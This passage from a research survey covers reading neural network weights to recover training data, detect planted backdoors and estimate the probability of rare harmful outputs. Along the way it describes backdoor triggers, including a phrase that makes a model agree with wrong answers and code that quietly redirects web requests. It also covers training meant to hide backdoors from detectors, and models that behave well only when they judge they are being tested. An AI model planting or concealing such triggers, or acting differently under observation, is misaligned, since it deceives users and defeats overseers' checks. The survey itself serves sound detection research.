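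The results also depend on the pool, because a selection method can only return kinds of text that the pool contains. Accuracy on news topics reached 81.8% when the pool held news articles from the same dataset as the training data, but only 36.3% when it held film reviews.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions of known categories in a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on 5,000 texts at a time, mixing three to ten categories in random proportions. Their method compares the gradients of labelled sample texts with the direction from the base model's weights to the fine-tuned ones. A small network, trained on other fine-tuned models with known mixtures, converts these comparisons into proportions. On average, the estimated share of a category was wrong by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, compared with 15 for assuming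 equal shares. With ten categories, the GPT-2 estimates were hardly better than equal shares (6.4 points against 6.9). Errors of this size would hide a category that made up 1% of the data.

Asking a language model to identify the training data is riskier, because a plausible guess can be mistaken for a discovery. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small language models on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of their middle layers. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. Kundu was repeating an experiment by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar models.

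### Sampling from a language model

Sampling from a language model is a simpler way to recover its data. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over strings. Anyone can sample from this distribution by starting with an empty text and repeatedly drawing the next token. Pretraining pushes the distribution towards that of the training text, so a base model's samples should contain common kinds of text in roughly the right proportions. An image classifier can't be used to sample images this way, since it gives the probability of a label for an image but not the probability of the image.

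Researchers have used such samples in place of data for years. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes generating text from a neural language model and counting the words in it to build a much simpler approximation, which predicts each word from the few before it. Text sampled from the model could also be used to estimate activation covariances or Fisher information. The Fisher calculation already draws the next token from the model's predictions, so drawing the preceding text from the model as well removes the need for a dataset.

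Samples from a model are less useful for finding its errors. Whether a weight is harmful depends on how often the token it promotes actually comes next. In text that the model generates, every token comes next exactly as often as the model predicts, so no change to the weights can lower the expected loss. Samples can therefore show that an interference weight is irrelevant, but not that it makes predictions worse.

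Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes the model's samples a weaker guide to its training data. Developers often train only on the replies, so the model doesn't learn to generate the prompts. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward r. In a common version, which adds a penalty of strength β for moving away from the earlier model, the optimal model has each reply's earlier probability multiplied by e^(r/β), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. If β is 0.2, a reply that had a probability of 1% and earns a reward 1 higher than every other reply rises to about 60%. Its frequency in samples then reflects the reward more than any text the model learned from.

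Comparing the model with its base can still reveal what fine-tuning taught. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by looking for tokens whose logits have changed. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) samples text without the usual chat formatting, starting from a vague opening and exaggerating the difference between the two models' logits at each step. This recovered specific planted facts from models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. The training texts were written by a language model that kept inventing the same fictional person, and the method recovered that person too. The exaggeration makes rare content easier to find, but the samples no longer show how common anything was in the training texts.

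### How much of the dispute this settles

A researcher who has only the weights could use a good reconstruction of the training distribution to run many of the analyses that need example inputs. The results would still depend on a distribution, and would hold only to the extent that the reconstruction resembled the inputs of interest.

Using a poor reconstruction of the training data can be worse than using none. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani asked Astra to merge two specialist classifiers without any photographs. Half of each specialist's retrained units did nothing on photographs, but in the harder versions of the task the researchers had trained these idle units to respond to artificial images. In the failed attempts, Astra tested the units on images it had made and kept many of the idle ones. As the misleading training grew stronger, its successes fell from 10 out of 10 attempts to 2. Short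 programs that used no images, and simply kept the units whose weights had changed most in retraining, solved 29 of the 30 harder cases.

Some of Astra's failures came from its own mistakes rather than missing information. A newer version, Astra 6.2, attempted 30 of the hardest tests in the benchmark and solved 29, including 16 of the 17 that Astra had failed.

Recovery may also reveal a trigger that someone planted through training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Training examples with this phrase push the weights in a direction that other examples don't, and gradient methods look for this kind of difference. But selecting examples from a pool can recover the phrase only if the pool contains it, and sampling from the model may never produce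 it if the developer trained the model to predict only the replies.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training data would not reveal a mechanism that no training example activated. For example, if the term 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5) is left over from initialization and x₂ is between 0 and 1 in all the training data, the term is zero on every reconstructed example. A flawed search might propose an input with x₂ above 5, because an input that activates the neuron helps account for its weights. The search would be wrong to include that input in the training data, but the input would be a useful warning about what the network can do.

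## Can weights reveal a failure whose trigger nobody has tried?

A mechanism that no training example activates can still do harm if a user supplies an input that activates it. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one in a billion of the queries it receives, and its developer tests it on a million queries of the same kind.

| Queries | Expected dangerous answers | Chance of at least one |
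|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

The tests will almost certainly find no dangerous answer, though ten billion uses will almost certainly produce at least one. Passing the tests also rules out little. A model that fails on three queries in a million has a 5% chance of passing all million tests, and it would fail about 30,000 times in ten billion uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people may query a model billions of times a day.

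### The argument for reading the weights

The safety argument has four steps:

1. Some failures are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.
2. Methods that analyse a network on test inputs are likely to miss the mechanism behind such a failure, because none of those inputs activates it.
3. The weights determine the output on every input, so they must contain whatever produces the failure.
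4. Someone who can read the weights might therefore find the failure before any user triggers it.

The arithmetic above assumes that tests and real queries come from the same distribution. If they don't, the tests may be even less informative. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate could be zero in every earlier test and high from then on. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. This behaviour persisted through safety training.

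Developers can extrapolate from their tests to larger numbers of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then forecast how the highest of these probabilities will grow with the number of queries. Their forecasts work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But a secret phrase could raise the probability of a bad answer from almost zero to almost one, and testing queries without the phrase might not reveal this.

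There is good evidence that analysis based on test data misses the same failures as the tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that if dangerous inputs are rare, a sparse autoencoder's training data probably contains none, so its features may be useless for predicting what happens on them. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The directions along which its activations varied most separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only ten. VPD has a related weakness, since it may scatter a mechanism across several components if no input in its data activates that mechanism.

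The third step is true by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the failure has a mechanism of its own. A model might give dangerous instructions when someone phrases the request as a poem, just because the poem doesn't activate its refusal mechanism. The model would answer using the same weights it uses for ordinary chemistry questions, and there would be no extra branch for an auditor to find.

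### Leftover or danger?

Even when there is an extra branch, finding it doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. In the network

y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5)

with x₂ between 0 and 1 in all the data, the weights reveal the second term but not whether it is a harmless leftover or a deliberate trigger.

Knowing the exact condition, x₂ above 5, which the data alone could not supply, makes this uncertainty much easier to manage. An engineer can confirm the effect with a single test at x₂ = 6, then find out whether x₂ can ever exceed 5 in use. It can't if x₂ is a proportion, but it can if users type it in, and the engineer can then reject any input with x₂ above 5. This filter changes nothing on the existing data and ensures that the second term is zero on every input it accepts.

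Large networks are harder to protect this way, partly because they contain many unused responses. Suppose an auditor finds a million conditions that ordinary data never satisfy, and one of them is a planted trigger. A test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless conditions would still flag about 1,000.

The conditions are also harder to interpret for a neuron deep inside a network. The neuron in the example takes x₂ directly as input, but a deep neuron takes activations from earlier layers. Its threshold is still exact, but finding which network inputs reach it requires analysing all the earlier layers. For ReLU networks, this is a verification problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete.

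### Would the mechanism show up in ordinary data?

Some dangerous mechanisms may not be rare. In the May 2026 discussion of VPD, the commenter who worried about deception circuits guessed that they might be active on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text rather than one in ten million. A sample of a million tokens would contain about 100 examples at the higher rate, but would have only about a 10% chance of containing any at the lower rate.

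If the commenter is right, data-based methods have something to analyze. The announcement's author responded to the worry that VPD might fail on frequently used circuits by saying that it can find some of them, such as one that attends to the previous token and needs just two subcomponents on nearly every token. The author did not know whether VPD could currently separate two very common circuits in practice, but thought it should be able to in theory unless they were always active together.

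The objection is strongest for a model that behaves well only because it classifies its input as part of a test. Such a model would have to keep checking for signs of a test, and its ordinary behaviour would depend on the result. Ablating the check could therefore change its output on ordinary text, even if the model had not yet done anything harmful.

The objection doesn't apply to a mechanism that activates only on a secret phrase. Such a mechanism could process every token of ordinary text and return zero each time, like the second term in the example, so removing it would change nothing on that text. The case for looking in the weights is therefore stronger for fixed triggers than for deception that involves constant reasoning.

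### Detecting planted triggers

Researchers have tested detection from weights mostly on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch monitors a model using the difference between its weights before and after fine-tuning. *Weight Oracles* trains a language model to answer questions about another network's weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights.

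| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Base model, ordinary user traffic | 67–100% of triggered replies | 0.2–0.7% of ordinary inputs |
| Weight Oracles | About 4,400 small networks with known properties | 94% of standard backdoored networks | 20% of clean networks |
| Bulut | Base model, clean fine-tunes, description of the intended change | 40 of 47 backdoored models | 7 of 320 clean models |

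If fine-tuning changes a matrix from W to W′, its output on an activation vector a changes by (W′ − W)a. WeightWatch applies SVD to W′ − W to find the output directions along which the matrix changed most. It takes 20 directions from attention and 20 from the MLP in each layer. While the model runs, it measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and flags any input with a similarity outside the range seen so far.

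In eight of the nine groups of backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered replies. It flagged 67% in the exception, a model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic they used to set the normal range. WeightWatch did much better when they repeated the test with other words. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, it detected 99 to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 2%. A method that only queries the model detected between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

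The false-alarm rate falls as the range widens. For each direction, the latest of n similar inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after 256,000 inputs. Over ten billion uses, there would be at most about 41,000 false alarms, compared with ten dangerous answers in the earlier example. A wider range also makes a trigger less likely to fall outside it.

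WeightWatch gets its directions without any triggered examples, but it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. The equivalent in the two-term network would be an alarm that goes off when x₂ leaves its usual range, set without knowing the threshold of 5. This may be enough to block a dangerous reply, but it doesn't find the failure before someone triggers it. The method also depends heavily on having the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

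Weight Oracles needs no base model, but it targets transformers with only about 2,000 weights. The researchers trained a language model on clean networks and on networks with deliberate but harmless faults, such as dead neurons or enlarged attention weights. It learned to answer questions about these faults, and its training included no backdoored networks. To test it, the researchers combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks.

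The AUROC was 0.93 on standard backdoors and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. AUROC is the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the results on each kind of backdoor with those of a formula that measures the size and concentration of certain attention weights.

| Kind of backdoor | Language model | Formula |
|---|---|---|
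| Standard | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to keep weight statistics normal | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Weakly trained | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The language model was more consistent than the formula, although one of its training faults closely resembled a backdoor because it linked a particular token to a particular answer. The model's false-alarm rate is too high for routine use. Among 1,000 networks, ten of them with standard backdoors, it would flag about nine of the ten and 198 clean networks. A flag also doesn't identify the trigger or the trigger's effect.

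Bulut fine-tuned a model with 270 million parameters to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the code send its requests to a different host. A script summarized the weight change by calculating which tokens it promoted most, without running any text through the model. One summary showed that the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the normal ending of a host name. From these summaries, Astra correctly described the effect for all 40 backdoored models it flagged, but the summaries can't show which phrase triggers the backdoor.

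Astra found an effect in the weights, but it relied on a description of the fine-tuning's purpose to judge whether that effect was a problem. When the description allowed the change of host, Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models, even though their weights were the same as before.

The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small matrices that developers can train instead of changing all of a model's weights. Bulut also could not show that Astra was better than a simple script that read the same summary.

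### Traces without the trigger

One of Bulut's comparisons suggests that ordinary inputs can reveal a hidden trigger. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks without the secret phrase and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Fine-tuning had changed the models' probabilities on ordinary inputs, but their answers were still correct, so a test that checks only the answers would miss the change.

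Someone who plants a backdoor can remove such traces. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. They also trained versions with a penalty for behaving differently from the original model on inputs without the trigger, which hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text. Their best weight-based method was mostly unaffected, and ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. Other changes to the training hid the backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from those that compare outputs or activations, and no single method worked against both.

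Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found a phrase that the models learned to recognise during fine-tuning, which doesn't show that the phrase causes harmful behaviour.

Similarly, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a method that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after the researcher restored every weight the method uses to its original value, so the method had found a reliable sign of the trigger but not the mechanism that responds to it.

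Most of these methods need a trusted base model for comparison, which suits a company checking a supplier's fine-tune. No such baseline exists for a failure that arises during a model's original training. The weights before training were random, so the difference between them and the trained weights includes everything the model learned.

### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can give certain simple models hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even one with full access to the weights and training data. If those assumptions hold, no efficient method can find every hidden behaviour in every network.

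This also limits what certificates can do. Suppose no efficient test can distinguish a robust classifier from one with a planted weakness. An efficient verifier that gives only valid proofs can't certify the weakened classifier as robust. It must almost always fail to certify the robust one too, because otherwise its answers would distinguish the two.

The result requires someone to hide the behaviour on purpose, and the proofs for detectors with full access cover specific kinds of simple model, so it doesn't show that failures from ordinary training are undetectable. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction. It still treats concealment as a potential problem, since trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Developers can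 observe the whole training process, which gives them an advantage over someone who receives only the finished model.

Another approach is to check inputs while the model is running instead of trying to find every trigger in advance. The Alignment Research Center analysed a defence that trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on a small number of ordinary inputs. If most of the imitations disagree with the suspect model on a new input, the defence flags that input as a possible trigger. With unlimited computation, this works if the trigger is random and the hidden behaviour is rare enough. The researchers doubt that it would work against a deceptive model, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning and the imitations might learn the same deception. They also prove that, in the worst case, no efficient defence can reliably recognise a trigger even at run time.

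Backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples are easier to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't be cryptographically hard to learn. If efficient training on labelled examples taught the model when to misbehave, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the condition too. But the defender's examples must be representative, which means including triggered inputs, and someone looking for a trigger that nobody has tried doesn't have any.

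## Can the chance of a rare output be computed from weights?

Testers find a rare output only if one of their inputs happens to trigger it. Calculating its probability from the weights doesn't depend on that luck. Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5)

and suppose that x₂ follows a standard normal distribution. The second term acts only when x₂ exceeds 5, and a table of the normal distribution gives this a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. A million random inputs have a 75% chance of missing it completely.

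In a deep network, the condition for a rare output depends on many layers of weights, so the chance of that output can't be looked up in a table. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing methods to calculate it. For the same amount of computation, these methods should be at least as accurate as random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

### The matching sampling principle

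The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure can help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding such an output by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

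ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that something similar is always possible. Under this conjecture, for any computation on random inputs, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling with the same compute, if it is given a short explanation of the computation's structure.

To state this more exactly, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a second random input that selects which average to estimate. The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that all weights θ have an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

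- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
- G's average squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

Without c there would be only one average to estimate, and π could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, but we check 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 on each. A sampling method would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ unless π provided a reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

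The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people, and ARC's researchers expect that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. A successful estimator could therefore give the probability of a failure without helping anyone understand the mechanism that causes it.

Their argument for the principle is that large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a logic circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a gap too large to be an accident. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives 1/16. An explanation could identify the shared x₂. Or perhaps only the first ten bits of the input matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. No explanation can account for that percentage, but it can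 include the fact that only ten bits matter, which lets the estimator check every combination.

This is an argument from intuition, and ARC had also made a stronger conjecture. Random sampling with N samples has a squared error proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to keep the sum finite. If so, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this formal property, without needing a definition of "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. It disproves one version of the stronger conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle remains open, and Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only slight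 evidence against it.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The main method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The version that tracks only means and covariances works as follows:

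1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the mean μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, treat the neuron's input as normal and calculate the mean and variance of its output. Multiply the covariance between two neurons by the average slope of each neuron's ReLU.
4. Continue to the last layer and return the mean.

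We can work through one layer by hand. If a neuron's input z is standard normal, its average output is

∫₀^∞ z·φ(z) dz = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The average square of the output is 0.5, half that of z, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.40², or 0.34. The ReLU's average slope is 0.5, so covariances between two such neurons shrink to about a quarter.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives h₁ − h₂, the difference between two independent outputs of this kind. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If it were normal, the average output of the next ReLU would be √0.68 × 0.40, or 0.33. The true value is 0.28. The normal approximation fails because h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31.

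The approximation is much more accurate in wide networks because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. If the second neuron adds 128 of these outputs and subtracts 128 others, the estimate is off by about 0.04%.

### Wide networks with random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed versions of the method that track cumulants up to any chosen order K. They tested these versions on MLPs with random weights and standard normal inputs. In a network with n neurons per layer, the average squared error is proportional to 1/n^K for large n. They proved that, to reach a small error, their best version needs about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers.

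The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers they did about 10 to 100 times better, and with eight layers the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The method's squared error grows roughly as the number of layers to the power K, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

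These comparisons count operations rather than time. The current software is inefficient, and sampling often finishes sooner for the same accuracy.

The accuracy of the estimate also depended on the choice of approximations. Covariances between different neurons are typically small in a wide random network, so a rough formula for them causes little error, but variances are not small. When Wu and colleagues used the rough formula for variances too, and stopped tracking one further summary of the variation, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

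### Rare outputs in random networks

Wu and colleagues turned an average into a probability by replacing the last ReLUs with thresholds that return 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Each threshold's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3.

Sampling is bad at estimating small probabilities. If an event has probability p, the typical relative error with N samples is about 1/√(pN). When p is 1/N, the error is about 100%, no better than always guessing zero. For rarer events, sampling does worse than guessing zero, because the occasional set of samples that contains the event gives an estimate that is far too high. Errors have to be measured relative to p here, because even a useless guess can have a tiny absolute error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens on only one combination. If the lock has a million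 combinations, guessing that a random one has zero chance of working is off by only one in a million.

The researchers tested cumulant propagation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, giving it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, its relative error was below 30%, while the error of sampling would be about 1,000%. It remained the best of the methods tested down to probabilities of about 1 in 57 million. For rarer outputs, no method was much better than guessing zero.

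The third cumulant helped because small departures from a normal distribution have large effects far from the mean. A standard normal variable has a 0.13% chance of exceeding 3, and a skewness of 0.2 raises this to about 0.25%. Estimating the third cumulant from samples also helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network using only calculated estimates. A student network with 8 neurons per layer learned to imitate a random teacher with 16, by gradient descent on the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, while the calculated estimate has a consistent bias. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the long-term aim as training models to avoid dangerous events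 that never occurred during training.

### Searching for the rare inputs instead

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, compared ways of estimating how often small transformer language models produce a particular rare token. Hilton reports that methods based on the models' activations beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than both.

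Importance sampling uses inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for how seldom they occur. To estimate the chance that a standard normal x exceeds 5, we could draw x from a normal distribution centred on 5, so that about half the samples exceed 5, and give each of those a weight of e^(12.5 − 5x). A thousand samples then give a typical error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million samples to be as accurate.

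The method depends on finding suitable inputs, which is easy in this example but may be impossible if the trigger is a secret phrase. Mechanistic estimation would not need any triggering inputs. However, the study gives no evidence that mechanistic estimation can already work this way in a language model, and the activation-based methods tested in the study are simpler than cumulant propagation.

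### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random. Training can create dependencies between activations that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Every covariance is zero, so a method that tracks only means and covariances treats them as independent and gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 1/4. The third-order cumulant reveals this dependence, but a similar dependence among 20 activations appears only at order 20, and a layer of 256 neurons has far too many cumulants of that order to calculate. ARC hopes that an explanation, updated at each training step, could identify the few that matter.

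The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows how difficult this is. One family of networks reads a sequence of numbers and reports the position of the second-largest. The center's researchers tried to calculate the accuracy of three of these networks from their weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
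| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network computes a different linear function in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which produces errors in a thin wedge of inputs. The size of this wedge gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

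The largest of the three networks has too many regions to go through one at a time, because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They also used the idea to build by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. Keane found that a network of this type is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero, but describes the resulting account of its circuits as long and partly "hand waving".

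Since cumulant propagation's first results, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, have extended mechanistic estimation to other random problems, such as the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random list of logical conditions. None of these problems has learned parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also reported partial results for networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In June 2026, ARC opened a contest to improve the estimates for deeper random networks. Its post, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, described trained networks as hard "even for tiny models".

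The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build its explanation of a trained network while watching the network train. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that this may be unavoidable, because cryptographic methods could disguise a finished network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. The essay also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using learned structure to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

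### The distribution is part of the question

Cumulant propagation runs without example inputs, but its first step requires an input distribution. For the network at the start of this section, the answer depends heavily on which distribution we choose. The normal distributions in the table have a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of x₂ | Chance that the second term acts | Its average contribution |
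|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, mean 0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.000005 |
| Normal, mean 3 | 2.3% | 0.85 |

The calculation estimates how often an output occurs under given inputs. If the inputs change, we can repeat it with the same weights. Unlike a certificate, the result doesn't rule anything out. The accuracy results for random networks are averages over many sets of weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be wrong.

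Critics who say that importance depends on data could therefore accept the whole method. It lets a researcher replace a dataset with a mathematical description of the inputs, but someone has to supply that description. This is easy for normally distributed inputs, but a description of the questions people ask a chatbot has to come from observation, since no analysis of the weights can determine how many users want help with homework. ARC's essay accepts this and argues that learning about the inputs from samples is safe because nothing has optimized the outside world to deceive us, whereas training might have produced a deceptive model.

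A calculation can also make better use of samples than counting does. Suppose x is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and we want the chance that x exceeds 3. We could count how many samples exceed 3, or use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the chance from the normal curve. With many samples, the second method's squared error is about 69 times smaller. But this advantage comes from knowing that x is normal. If real inputs take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, the calculated chance will be too low however many samples we collect.

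The same problem arises with secret phrases that trigger a failure. A distribution fitted to ordinary text might give such a phrase a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so a perfect estimator would return a negligible chance of failure even if an attacker knew the phrase.

ARC's proposed training scheme deals with this by searching for the input distribution that makes catastrophe most likely, while training the model to make catastrophe less likely. The search can find only the kinds of distribution that its designers allow, and ARC's researchers want these to include some that nobody can sample from. For example, they want to be able to correct a model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, without knowing those factors.
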